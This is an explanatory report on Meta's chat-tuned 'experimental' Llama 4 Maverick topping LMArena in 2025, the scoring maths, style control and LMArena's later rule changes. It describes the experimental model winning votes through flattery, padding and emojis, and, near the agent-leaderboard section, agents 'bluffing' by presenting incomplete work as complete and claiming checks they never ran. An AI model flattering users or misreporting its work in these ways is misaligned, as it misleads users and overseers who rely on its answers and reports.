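# The Llama 4 Maverick entry on LMArena and the dispute over leaderboard models tuned for style

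## What Meta entered on LMArena in April 2025, and how the difference came to light

Llama 4 Maverick is a large language model that Meta released on 5 April 2025 for anyone to download. Meta advertised it with a score of 1417 on LMArena, a public website where people compare chatbots and vote. The score ranked second, but it came from an unreleased version of Maverick tuned for chat. When LMArena ranked the version that people could download, it came 32nd.

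### How LMArena turns votes into scores

LMArena started in the spring of 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project of the research group LMSYS, and took the name Arena in January 2026. A visitor types any prompt, two models with hidden names reply side by side, and the visitor votes for the better reply or declares a tie. The site reveals the names only after the vote. Each comparison is called a battle. There is no answer key, so a vote records only the visitor's preference.

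Ranking models by how often they win makes a model that has mostly met weak opponents look better than it is, as Singh, Nan and colleagues explain in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) dealt with this problem by using the Elo system from chess, which moves a player's rating up or down after each game. LMArena later switched to the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that uses all the battles together to find the one strength number per model that best accounts for the results. That number, put on a chess-like scale, is the Arena score. Many people still call it an "Elo", as Meta did in its announcement.

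The scores connect to votes through a formula. If R_A and R_B are the Arena scores of models A and B, then, leaving ties aside,

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

If A leads B by 100 points, the exponent is −100/400, or −0.25, and 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56. Since 1/(1 + 0.56) is about 0.64, A should win about 64% of its battles against B. A 50-point lead gives A about 57%, and a 20-point lead gives it 53%, which is close to even.

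The predicted win rate between two models depends only on the gap between their scores. Adding 500 points to every model on the site would change no prediction, so a score of 1417 can be interpreted only alongside other models' scores. Gaps also add up. If A is 100 points above B, and B is 100 points above C, then A is 200 points above C and should beat it about 76% of the time, even if A and C have never been compared. This lets LMArena rank many models without pairing each one with every other, but it also means that a win rate calculated from two scores is a prediction and may never have been observed.

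People cared about the LMArena ranking partly because the alternatives had got worse. Singh and colleagues argue that multiple-choice tests no longer resembled the open-ended things people use chatbots for, while LMArena received new questions from real users every day. They call it the de facto standard for comparing such models, with great influence over the press, the industry and academic work. Several of them work at Cohere, which enters its own models on the site, but their critics would probably not disagree on this point. In The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025), the independent researcher Simon Willison said it was the most widely respected general benchmark "because all of the other ones suck".

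Developers also used the site to test models before launch. By April 2025, according to LMArena (2025), it had evaluated more than 400 models and run more than 300 pre-release evaluations. So it was normal for Meta to test an unfinished Maverick there. Singh and colleagues later counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to the launch, a much more unusual number.

### The release and its fine print

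Meta released two Llama 4 models for download on Saturday 5 April, a smaller one called Scout and the mid-sized Maverick. Maverick has 400 billion parameters but uses only 17 billion of them on any one piece of text, which makes it cheap to run for its size. Meta promoted this efficiency in its launch announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), writing that Maverick offered a best-in-class ratio of performance to cost, "with an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena".

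The qualification appears in the same sentence as the score, but it is easy to miss because the sentence is about Llama 4 Maverick, and two bullet points later Meta invited readers to download Llama 4 Maverick that same day. The announcement describes at length how Meta trained the model, including the several stages of tuning after the main training run. It does not explain how Meta tuned the chat version or warn that the download was a different version.

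Meta published a chart of various models' performance against their price, with Maverick at the top. FastML's *Llama 4 smells bad* points out that the chart left out Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the only model ahead of Maverick on LMArena. Gemini led by about 20 points, so voters rated the two almost equally. Meta disclosed in small print under the chart that the Maverick it had tested was "optimized for conversationality".

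Few people read that far on the first day. Beebom's *Meta Releases Llama 4 AI Models* was typical of the early coverage. It reported in its headline that Llama 4 beat GPT-4o and Grok 3 on LMArena, and its summary attributed the score of 1417 to "the Llama 4 Maverick model", omitting the word "experimental". The result was remarkable for an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, because it appeared to put a free model above the best that OpenAI and xAI were selling.

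Over the weekend, many users remarked that Maverick behaved quite differently on LMArena than it did at companies hosting the downloadable version, even with the system prompt (the standing instructions) that Meta recommended. Nathan Lambert, who collected these complaints in Interconnects' *Llama 4* (2025) on 7 April, had found the explanation in the announcement: "it is just a different model". Other researchers had noticed the same thing in Meta's documentation, and TechCrunch was the first outlet to report it, according to The Verge.

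At the time, Ahmad Al-Dahle, who ran generative AI at Meta, said that the uneven quality people were seeing came from hosting companies that had not yet set the models up properly, and that this would take several days to fix. That may well be true of some of the complaints, and Lambert also suspected hosting trouble behind certain strange results on very long texts. But it can't explain the difference on LMArena, since Meta itself had written that the version there was a special one. Al-Dahle also flatly denied a more serious rumour, that Meta had trained Llama 4 on the test questions of other benchmarks. The LMArena dispute doesn't depend on whether that rumour is true.

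LMArena responded on 7 or 8 April (accounts differ, probably because of time zones). The entry's name on the site was "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, LMArena said Meta had not been clear enough that it had tuned this model specially to please human voters. LMArena promised to revise its policies, released more than 2,000 of the battles for public inspection, and said it would add the downloadable Maverick to the leaderboard under its own name.

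From here on, "experimental Maverick" means the chat-tuned version that scored 1417, and "released Maverick" means the version whose parameters Meta published as Llama-4-Maverick-17B-128E-Instruct.

### Where the released version landed

The released Maverick's ranking came within the week. A post on X of 11 April, included in Techedt's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*, put it in 32nd place, and The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) gave the same rank in an update the next day. The score that circulated with the ranking was about 1273. That is consistent with FastML's list, which has the released Maverick just behind models from the Athene and Hunyuan families and just ahead of GPT-4o mini, OpenAI's small, inexpensive model from the previous summer.

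If 1273 is right, the two Mavericks were 144 points apart. By the formula, voters comparing them side by side should have picked the experimental version roughly 70% of the time, since 1/(1 + 10^(−0.36)) is about 0.69. The gap was about seven times as large as the one between the experimental Maverick and the top model on the site, which was about 20 points.

I think the widely quoted fall from 2nd to 32nd is the less informative of the two figures, because its size depends on how many other models scored in between.

 

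Ranking 32nd on the leaderboard did not mean that 31 models were better. The Decoder noted that score differences between models were often marginal, and that the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The released Maverick did better on other measures. The testing firm Artificial Analysis, which combines seven standard tests into one index, gave it 49 points at first and 50 after changing how it marked multiple-choice answers. That was level with GPT-4o, above Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a little below the Chinese model DeepSeek V3, at 53. On another composite index, Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* places it 15th of the 101 models tracked at the time of its release. It did badly on at least one thing Meta had boasted about, handling long documents. In a test of story comprehension at 120,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), it got 28% right, against 91%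 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These are the results of a respectable model with a serious weakness, and they don't support ranking it as the second-best chatbot in the world.

Developers choosing a model had a practical problem, which Willison described to The Verge: "I can't even use the model that they got a high score on."

### What the voters were reading

LMArena published about 2,000 battles, each with the user's prompt, both replies and the vote. Its statement did not explain how it had chosen them, so although they are good evidence of the experimental Maverick's style, they are poor evidence of how often that style won.

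The Decoder found that the LMArena version's replies were consistently longer and more heavily formatted than those of its rivals, with frequent emoticons. A reader commenting on Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi said the model would praise the question, write a thousand words or more in answer to something simple, use emojis, numbered lists and bold type throughout, keep up a wacky persona, and reach the answer after 500 words at best. The reader guessed that the padding helped hide mistakes, since voters may overlook one in the middle of a long reply that they would notice in the first line. That is speculation, but a reporter who went through the battles for Beebom's *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark* was baffled that users kept preferring replies that were "often incorrect and overly verbose".

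Surge AI and FastML each give an example of the experimental Maverick's style, though neither says whether its example comes from the published set. In Surge AI's example, the model was asked what time it was and responded with a series of bulleted options, bold text and emojis, but never gave a plain answer. Surge AI is a data company that thinks LMArena rewards looks over accuracy, and it has an interest in saying so. FastML's example is a technical question about queries, keys and values, which a language model uses to determine which earlier words are relevant to the current one. The experimental Maverick explained them using an analogy to family reunions. Such an analogy might help a beginner, but FastML complained that the model was "yappy" and also made things up.

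The released Maverick had little of this. Lambert called the experimental version's character "juvenile" but found the version on other hosts "quite smart", with "a reasonable tone".

Specialists preferred the version that voters ranked 144 points lower. In *Llama Does Not Look Good 4 Anything*, Mowshowitz called the winning replies "absurdly obnoxious and bad" and wondered whether people really prefer flattery and length. The disagreement may come partly from how each group saw the model. A voter sees one reply next to one rival, while a critic reading through the published battles sees the same compliments and emojis dozens of times. Lambert thought the entry had backfired on Meta, because the chatty version was the easiest to find and talk to, and it was hurting the reputation of the better-behaved model that Meta had actually released.

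## Did the entry break the rules? Meta's defence, LMArena's answer and the rules since

The experimental Maverick did not belong on LMArena's public leaderboard. LMArena's rules in April 2025 limited the leaderboard to models that outsiders could obtain or use, and Meta had not released this one. But LMArena, not Meta, had promised to follow those rules, and Meta had disclosed more than some of its critics acknowledged.

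### Meta's defence and the case against it

Meta could fairly say that it had never hidden the difference. The entry's name and the announcement both included the word "experimental", and the small print mentioned the tuning. Meta spokesperson Ashley Gabriel told The Verge that "we experiment with all types of custom variants", in a report that the AI Incident Database reproduces. In the fuller statement that AiNews quotes, Meta called the entry a chat-optimised version that "also performs well on LM Arena", and said it would now see how developers customised the released version.

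Meta's defence has some merit. Developers can tune an open-weight model for their own purposes, so it is useful to know how well Maverick can do after extra tuning for conversation. Meta would have had a better case if it had published the chat version or explained how to make one.

In an April 2025 interview titled *Mark Zuckerberg*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Meta's chief executive about Maverick's low ranking, which Patel gave as 35th. Zuckerberg replied that it had been "relatively easy" for the team to tune a version that could be "way at the top", and that the released version had no such tuning. He also said that many benchmarks were easy to game and that optimising too much for them had made Meta's products worse.

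This may be a good criticism of LMArena, but it doesn't do much to defend Meta, which had cited the score in its launch announcement. If a high score was easy to get and a poor guide to quality, it was also a poor reason to choose Maverick. Zuckerberg's account also makes the score sound less accidental than the company's statement did.

Critics pointed out that people use these scores to choose a model. Anyone who downloaded Maverick because of its 1417 score got a model that ranked below older rivals such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In a post quoted in VentureBeat's *Meta defends Llama 4 release against reports of mixed quality, blames bugs*, Nathan Lambert called the results "fake" and the failure to release the winning model "a major slight to Meta's community". "Fake" goes too far, since real voters preferred the replies of a real model. But Meta had put its chart on the Llama download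 site, where people were about to download the other version. The chart also compared performance with price. Hosting companies usually charge by the token, so a version that writes longer replies costs more per answer, and nobody could buy the high-scoring version to find out how much more.

LMArena made a narrower complaint, saying in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that "Meta's interpretation of our policy" was not what it expected from developers and that Meta should have been clearer about the customisation. This is a fair criticism of the label, because a reader could easily take "experimental" to mean an early build of the same Maverick and would not learn from it that Meta had tuned the model for the kind of preference LMArena measures.

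### What the rules required

LMArena did not specifically forbid developers to test customised models, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reported, but its rules for listing a model were different from its rules for testing one. Some of the press coverage, including heise online's, made it sound as though Meta had found a loophole.

The policy dates from March 2024, and its last update before the Llama 4 launch was on 31 May 2024. In it, LMSYS (2024) promised that the public leaderboard would "only include models that are accessible to other third parties". A model qualified in any of three ways:

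- its weights were open;
- programmers could reach it through a public API, a connection for sending requests to a model;
- the public could use it as a service, like Google's Bard chatbot.

Developers could also submit unreleased models for testing. LMSYS would hide such a model's name from voters, give the developer the result privately and then remove the model from the site.

LMSYS set no limits on tuning, so LMArena could have listed the experimental Maverick, even with its emojis, if Meta had published the model's weights. Because Meta hadn't, LMArena was free to test the model but should have kept it off the public list.

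The entry most likely reached the public leaderboard through a provision for models released in the middle of a private test. LMSYS would "immediately switch" such a model to the process for public ones. LMArena later explained in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that it used to announce the score of a privately tested model once it had 2,000 votes, counting from the start of testing. A model could therefore gather its votes in private and have a public score ready for launch day. This is harmless if the developer releases the model that it tested. In April 2025, however, Meta released a different Llama 4 Maverick from the one LMArena had votes for. The policy did not include a step for checking that the two were the same, and apparently nobody at LMArena checked.

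LMArena therefore deserves more of the blame than it accepted. It had made the promise about public availability to its readers, and it decided which models to list. It should have questioned the entry's name, which included "Experimental" and what looks like a date, 26 March, ten days before the launch. Willison called LMArena's statement a "pseudo-apology" for letting this happen, which seems fair.

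Meta seems to have broken no written rule. LMArena's policy did not require developers to say they had customised a model, and it did not forbid them from advertising a score from a private test. This doesn't excuse Meta, because it knew from the start that the model with the score was not the one people could download, and it benefited when readers confused the two.

In the same response to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, LMArena wrote that it had "always been our policy" to publish results only for publicly available models. That was the policy, but Singh and colleagues questioned whether LMArena enforced it. They objected that nothing guaranteed that the version on the leaderboard matched the one the public could use. In Maverick's case, the two versions clearly differed.

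### The rumour about test questions, the poor early results and LeCun's account

People often conflate the dispute over the two versions with two other complaints about Llama 4: that Meta had trained the models on benchmark test questions, and that the models performed badly.

The rumour about test questions began with a post on 1point3acres, a Chinese-language forum in North America, and spread to Reddit. According to VentureBeat, the poster claimed to be a researcher in Meta's generative AI organisation and alleged that its leaders had suggested mixing test sets into the later stages of training to make the results presentable. This would have been much more serious cheating, because a model that has already seen the questions can do well without the ability the test is meant to measure. VentureBeat described the post as unverified, and many people on Reddit doubted that it was authentic.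 Meta's Ahmad Al-Dahle denied the claim, writing that "we would never do that". Training on test sets would do little to explain the score of 1417 anyway, since LMArena has no answer key to memorise.

Maverick did perform poorly. In one independent test, it got 16% on aider polyglot, a set of 225 programming tasks, far below DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Al-Dahle blamed early problems at the hosting companies, but Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, later told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that Meta had put everything it had into Llama 3 and had "unwittingly killed the pipeline" in the process. This suggests that Llama 4 was weaker than Meta had hoped. But releasing a disappointing model is not dishonest, and it doesn't affect whether Meta was entitled to advertise a different model's score.

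In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who was leaving Meta after more than a decade, told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 "results were fudged a little bit". Slashdot's *Results Were Fudged* quotes him as saying in the interview that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results".

LeCun was a very senior figure, but he did not run the Llama 4 project. He had been chief AI scientist of Meta's Fundamental AI Research team, according to the biographical note in LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, while Al-Dahle led the generative AI organisation. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that LeCun had recently said he had had almost nothing to do with Meta's large language models since the first Llama. He was not a neutral observer, because he regards such models as a dead end on the way to superintelligence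 and was leaving to start a company that takes a different approach.

His statement still matters because it shows that one of Meta's best-known scientists, and not only competitors and disappointed users, regarded what the team had done as manipulation. LeCun also said that Zuckerberg was "really upset", lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation. Zuckerberg had sounded much calmer about it on Patel's podcast, though chief executives don't usually show that kind of anger in such interviews.

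The interview adds less evidence about what Meta did. Meta had already disclosed in small print that the LMArena score came from a different version. LeCun's use of the plural "benchmarks" may mean that the team switched versions for other tests too, but the published quotations don't identify any. They also don't support the rumour about test questions, because choosing a different model for each test doesn't involve training a model on the answers.

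### How LMArena changed its rules

LMArena had promised new policies, but its first revision did little to prevent another mismatch. A mid-2025 version of its *Chatbot Arena Policy* defined public availability more precisely. For example, an API now had to have transparent pricing and documentation. The policy also required companies that offered third-party endpoints, which are services built on other companies' models, to disclose which models they used and keep the service unchanged while it was on the leaderboard. LMArena did not set these conditions for companies that entered their own models, as Meta had done. It also kept the provision for switching a privately tested model to the public process on release.

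LMArena became more careful about names. In September 2025 it listed versions of the image generator Seedream 4 separately because different companies hosted them. That December, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, it renamed grok-4-fast to grok-4-fast-chat "to better reflect the specific model variant", a day after adding a reasoning version of the same model.

By 30 April 2026, the date of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), LMArena explicitly required that a model given a public score shortly before general availability, which it calls early release, be the same model the developer releases. The developer must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it intends to release, let visitors chat with it on LMArena, and publicly commit to releasing it within two weeks of the score. LMArena removes the entry until it can evaluate the model again if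 it finds that the two differ, or if the developer misses the two-week deadline or withdraws access within 30 days.

LMArena's other current policy page, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, is undated but probably newer, because it covers agent mode and LMArena launched its leaderboard for agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks) only in June 2026. The identity rule is the same on both pages. On the newer one, LMArena restricts the leaderboard to "first-party foundation models" available to the global public, which appears to exclude the third-party services it accepted in 2025. LMArena has also dropped a sentence that allowed developers to choose a system prompt for a public model.

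### Would the new rules have stopped Meta?

On paper, the current rules would have barred the entry, but so would the old ones. Meta had not made the experimental Maverick public, so to list it today Meta would have to use early release and confirm in writing that it intended to release that exact model. It apparently had no such plan. A large company would probably not risk signing a false statement, which is a much more serious step than using a vague label.

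LMArena requires this confirmation only for early release, which Meta did not need in 2025. Meta tested one version of Maverick privately, then released a different one for download on launch day. When a model goes straight from private testing to a public launch, LMArena now marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. This helps only if the new votes are for the released model. If LMArena again failed to notice that there were two versions, it could keep collecting votes for the wrong one.

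LMArena also doesn't explain how it would establish that two versions differ. It can run a published open-weights model itself and compare the replies, but with a closed model it has to rely on what the developer's servers send back, and a small difference could be very hard to detect. Users told the two Mavericks apart within days because their styles were so different, but a subtler mismatch might go unnoticed for much longer.

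A system prompt could produce a similar difference without changing the model's weights. Under the April 2026 rules, a developer could have instructed its model to be warm and funny and to use plenty of emojis, and LMArena did not require the developer to publish those instructions. Customers would have had the same model but might have got quite different replies. The newer page neither permits nor forbids this, so it isn't clear whether developers can still do it.

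Developers may still tune a model to please voters, as long as they make that model public. Between October 2025 and March 2026, LMArena added at least five Amazon models with "experimental-chat" in their names, almost the same label that Meta had used. The label alone doesn't show that the model on LMArena differs from the one the company released, because a company can make an experimental model available to everyone. LMArena's rules still apply only to its own leaderboard, and they don't ban companies from quoting a private test score in an advertisement.

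## How much of the score came from style, and whether style should count

Some of the experimental Maverick's 1417 points came from style, but nobody has published exactly how many. The model fell in LMArena's ranking in April 2025 when LMArena adjusted for length, formatting, emojis and tone. A rough calculation from LMArena's figures suggests that length and formatting could explain 50 to 100 of the 144 points separating the two Mavericks. Whether that makes the score misleading depends on what a vote should measure.

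### Should a leaderboard reward style?

There is a good case for letting style count, because a chatbot has to communicate with people. Clear layout makes an answer easier to use, and many people like a friendly tone. LMSYS wrote in its August 2024 post *Does style matter?* that "it's not just what you say, but how you say it". LMArena still held this view in July 2026, when *Factuality in the Arena* said that "Rewarding style is not an incorrect thing to do."

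*Search Arena* (2025), a study of votes on chatbots that search the web, adds that the voter also wrote the prompt. Only the voter knows what they wanted, so an outsider who prefers the losing reply may have a different need in mind.

Surge AI thinks this is far too generous. It argues that voters skim for a couple of seconds and choose whatever looks competent, even when it is wrong. One of its examples is hard to defend as a matter of taste, because the winning reply said that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117, so batter meant for the rectangular pan would overflow the round one.

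Surge also re-read 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. Leaving ties aside, it would have disagreed with about half if voters had chosen at random, so taken literally, the result means the votes contained no information about which reply Surge would prefer. The figure may be too high to trust. Surge doesn't explain how it chose the votes, who re-read them or how it handled ties, and careful judges often disagree about two decent replies. Surge also sells human evaluation, and Sacra's *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model* lists it among the companies whose public benchmarks help sell such products.

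*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) offers better evidence on what voters reward. The researchers took 10,000 English conversations from LMArena, had an AI model judge which reply showed more of each trait, and compared its judgements with the votes. They scored each trait from −1 to 1, where 0 means the trait does not help predict the winner. Structured formatting scored 0.17, verbosity 0.16 and factual correctness 0.11. Voters tended to favour the reply the AI judged more accurate, but formatting and length predicted their choices better.

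Experts like long replies too. In another dataset that Findeis and colleagues analysed, verbosity scored about 0.31 among expert annotators and 0.37 among non-experts. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) also found that length had the strongest association with people's ratings of AI replies, although the researchers hadn't asked about length when they surveyed what people valued.

Surge is right that voters sometimes reward a wrong answer because it looks good, but it hasn't shown that this is typical. Careless mistakes would mostly cancel out over thousands of battles, but a consistent preference for long replies does not, and a developer can tune a model to exploit it.

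### How style control works

LMSYS's answer was style control, which estimates the effect of length and formatting on votes and removes it from the scores. It starts by counting four things in each reply: tokens, headers, bold passages and lists. For each of them, it calculates the relative difference between the two replies,

d = (a − b) / (a + b)

where a is the count for reply A and b the count for reply B. Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional. A reply of 40 tokens against one of 20 gives 0.33, while 520 against 500 gives only 0.02, although the gap is 20 tokens both times.

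LMSYS then standardises each difference, so that a value of 1 means one standard deviation, a common measure of how much something varies from battle to battle. Calling the standardised differences z₁ to z₄, it adds them to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)))

Here β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two models, and each γ is the weight that voters appear to give one feature of style. LMArena finds the βs and γs that together best fit the votes. It then ranks the models by β alone, which amounts to predicting which model would win if both replies had the same length and formatting. Multiplying a β or a γ by 400/ln(10), or about 174, converts it into Arena points.

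The fitted weights were 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. A reply one standard deviation longer than its rival therefore gained about 43 points, and the three kinds of formatting gained 3 to 5 points each. When LMSYS left length out of the calculation, the weight for lists rose to 0.111, mostly because voters preferred long replies, which tend to contain lists.

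Suppose that model A writes 900 tokens with headers, lists and bold text, and model B writes 300 tokens of plain prose. The relative difference in length is (900 − 300)/1,200, or 0.5. For each kind of formatting it is 1, the maximum, because B uses none. How many standard deviations these amount to depends on the spread across all battles. If each is two, purely for illustration, A's advantage from style is

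2 × (0.249 + 0.031 + 0.024 + 0.019) = 0.646

or about 112 points, of which length contributes 87. If the two models are equally strong, A should win about 66% of such battles.

Suppose A and B always write like this and A wins only 60% of the time. A would lead by 70 points in the ordinary scores, but B would lead by 42 with style control, because A wins less often than would be expected from its style alone.

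The adjustment changed the August 2024 leaderboard considerably, though ChatGPT-4o stayed first. Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

If the rival reply has no headers, the formula gives a relative difference of 1 whether a reply has one header or twenty. In that case, style control can detect that the reply is more formatted than its rival but can't distinguish sensible formatting from absurd formatting, which matters for a model known for excess.

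### Emojis, tone and the experimental Maverick

LMArena extended the method in April 2025, the month Llama 4 launched. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues counted the emojis in each reply and used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to label its tone on a five-level scale from very negative to very positive. They added both measures to the regression alongside length and formatting, and called the extension sentiment control.

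LMArena's other copy of the post includes a sample of a "very positive" reply to a question about which actor had a Doberman called Kirk. The reply calls the question "very specific and delightful", names James Dean, and continues for several paragraphs about Dean and the dog. It starts and ends with emojis. The post doesn't identify the model, but the reply closely resembles what people complained about in the experimental Maverick.

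Chen and colleagues fitted the weights twice, once with every feature and once with only emojis and tone:

| Feature | All features | Emojis and tone only |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.2381 | – |
| Headers | 0.0290 | – |
| Lists | 0.0201 | – |
| Bold text | 0.0135 | – |
| Emojis | −0.0039 | −0.0048 |
| Very negative tone | −0.0034 | 0.0008 |
| Negative tone | −0.0428 | −0.0516 |
| Neutral tone | −0.0258 | −0.0463 |
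| Positive tone | 0.0146 | 0.0262 |
| Very positive tone | 0.0285 | 0.0419 |

Emojis, the most noticeable feature, seem to have had almost no effect by themselves on the experimental Maverick's score. Their weight is slightly negative and accounts for less than a point. Cheerfulness raised the score, but much less than length did.

Tone looks more powerful in the raw win rates. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time, equivalent to a lead of about 100 points. Taken at face value, the weights imply that only about 9 of those points come from tone itself. The rest presumably comes from things that accompany a cheerful tone, such as longer replies and newer models, which Chen and colleagues thought were more emotionally expressive than older ones. Very negative replies also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some people ask a chatbot to insult them and are disappointed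 when it won't.

With all these features controlled for, the experimental Maverick and xAI's Grok-3 dropped in the ranking, and the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose "noticeably". This is the most direct evidence that style raised the experimental Maverick's position. But Chen and colleagues don't give the changes in points, so estimating the size of the effect requires a rougher calculation.

Comparing the two versions of Maverick gives an estimate of how much style contributed to the score. They presumably share the same underlying model, so most of the 144-point gap between them should come from Meta's tuning. Under the April 2025 weights, a lead of one standard deviation in length and in all three kinds of formatting added about 52 points, so it would have taken a lead of nearly 2.8 standard deviations to account for the whole gap.

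Findeis and colleagues ran the released Maverick on the prompts from the battles LMArena had published, and had an AI model compare its replies with the experimental version's. When the AI judged one reply more verbose, it chose the experimental one at least 98% of the time, and it was almost as consistent for bold or italic text and for enthusiasm. These results show how consistently the two versions differed, but not by how much. If the typical difference was one to two standard deviations, which seems plausible, length and formatting explain roughly 50 to 100 of the 144 points. The rest could come from tone, traits that LMArena didn't measure, or better answers.

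### What the adjustment gets wrong

Style control relies on correlations between style and winning, so it would take away points a model deserved if its long replies won because they were better. LMSYS gave the example of a reasoning question, where working through the problem step by step makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right.

A French study suggests that this is a real problem. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site similar to LMArena. Among shorter replies, one standard deviation of extra length was associated with 45% higher odds of winning. Among longer ones, the figure was only 6%. This roughly fits the idea that people want a complete answer and don't care about length beyond that, and it fits less well with the idea that length itself impresses them.

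On Compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, turning on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th. Most people who follow AI would find the adjusted order more believable, but this doesn't make it more accurate.

To test whether adjusting for style makes a ranking a better measure of ability, Zilinskas and colleagues compared their rankings with Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, which does not use votes. The unadjusted ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the index. Adjusting for formatting gave 0.70, and adjusting for length and language as well gave 0.64. The difference between 0.72 and 0.70 is small enough to be chance, but the correlation should have risen if removing style left a purer measure of ability. They recommend publishing the adjusted and unadjusted rankings side by side.

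The method can also remove too little. LMArena's weights are averages over many models, so they may understate how much voters favor an unusually ingratiating one. The regression also adjusts only for the features LMArena measures. Findeis and colleagues found that the experimental Maverick almost always engaged more actively with the user and used more personal pronouns such as "I" and "you", neither of which is in LMArena's formula. Flattery is also missing, except where the tone label captures it, so a model that praises every question can keep most of any votes it gains that way.

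An experiment that showed voters the same content in different styles could settle much of this. LMSYS wrote in 2024 that it looked forward to running randomised trials, and two years later Zilinskas and colleagues were still calling for such an experiment.

In their data, an extra standard deviation of bold text went with 16% higher odds of winning when the user had sent only one message before voting, but only 3% higher odds in longer conversations. This may mean that bold text sways users less as a conversation goes on, though differences between people who continue a conversation and those who don't could also explain the gap. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports a possibly related result from mid-2025, when the released Maverick, which had a plainer style, scored significantly higher once LMArena included votes from later in a session.

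### From style control to checking the work

LMArena made style control the default, probably between April and mid-July 2025. In April it was still comparing its overall ranking with a separate style-controlled one. Its *Leaderboard Changelog*, which starts in mid-July, doesn't list the switch, but by 26 August LMArena was announcing an exception to the default. The text leaderboard still opened in the style-controlled view in late October 2026, according to the benchmark tracker LLM Reference. A company that repeated Meta's approach today would therefore gain less from long, heavily formatted replies.

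The August exception was for search, where LMArena had noticed that style affected votes differently than in ordinary chat. It went back to the plain Bradley–Terry model there while it studied why. Deciding what counts as style is harder for search replies, because a list of sources makes an answer look authoritative but also lets the reader check it.

In May 2026 LMArena used the same statistical technique to correct a bias towards the reply on the left of the screen, which it had found in battles that began as ordinary chats. Correcting for length and layout remains contentious because, unlike a reply's position on the screen, they can make the reply better.

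LMArena's factuality ranking, introduced in July 2026, avoids some of this argument by checking for errors directly. AI agents search the web to check the claims in a sample of battles, and the reply whose claims are more likely to be true wins on factuality. LMArena combines these results with the votes, giving factuality a weight of 25%. It found only a weak positive correlation between how much people liked a model and how factual it was. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was one of the two models that dropped most.

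The factuality ranking is a better response to the cake-pan problem than style control, because it penalises the mistake and leaves the formatting alone. But it is biased towards short answers, since a model can avoid errors by saying very little. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* acknowledges that the checking is "very pedantic" and that a long reply which is 90% true may be more useful than a short one without errors. The ranking is off by default, so most visitors probably never see it.

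Agent Arena, LMArena's June 2026 leaderboard for agents, moves further from votes on appearance, because it has no head-to-head votes. LMArena assigns models to sessions at random and compares the results. At launch, Arena averaged five signals:

- whether the user clicked to approve or disapprove of the result;
- whether the user's messages contained more praise than complaint;
- whether the model successfully fixed its work after a correction;
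- how quickly it recovered from a failed computer command;
- whether it tried to use a tool that didn't exist.

The last two signals depend on what the model did, such as whether a command succeeded, but the first three still depend on the user's reaction, so a pleasant manner could raise them. Behaviour was also hard to measure. At first, the correction signal gave no credit to a model that got things right the first time, and the command signal ignored sessions in which nothing had failed. LMArena fixed both problems in the autumn of 2026.

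LMArena found that agents also sometimes left out part of a job and presented the result as complete, which it called "bluffing". Its Alignment Index, launched on 8 October 2026, tracks such deception along with unauthorised actions and false attribution. LMArena compared 27 models over 90,000 sessions and found that even the leading ones sometimes claimed to have done checks they hadn't.

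## Private testing of many versions: "The Leaderboard Illusion" and LMArena's reply

Besides tuning a model's style, a developer could raise its LMArena score by testing many unreleased versions in battles and publishing only the highest scorer. "The Leaderboard Illusion," by Singh and colleagues, argues that this distorts the whole leaderboard. The practice does raise scores, but luck probably accounts for little more than ten points of the gain. The rest comes from finding a version that voters prefer.

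### How the study counted private models

Singh and colleagues published *The Leaderboard Illusion* in April 2025, revised it in May and presented it later that year at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The paper draws on about two million battles and covers 243 public models from 42 developers. It grew out of a complaint by Cohere, where several of the researchers work. In November 2024, Cohere noticed that its open-weight model Aya Expanse was getting fewer battles than proprietary models. In the discussions that followed, Cohere learned that some companies were testing several private variants at once.

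LMArena removes private battles from the data it releases, so the researchers had to find the hidden models themselves. Between January and March 2025 they ran a script that collected 5,864 battles, about 150 a day. The script asked each anonymous model to identify itself, then asked a trivial question, such as the capital of England, and voted for a tie. LMArena discards votes from battles in which a model reveals its identity, so the script should not have affected the rankings.

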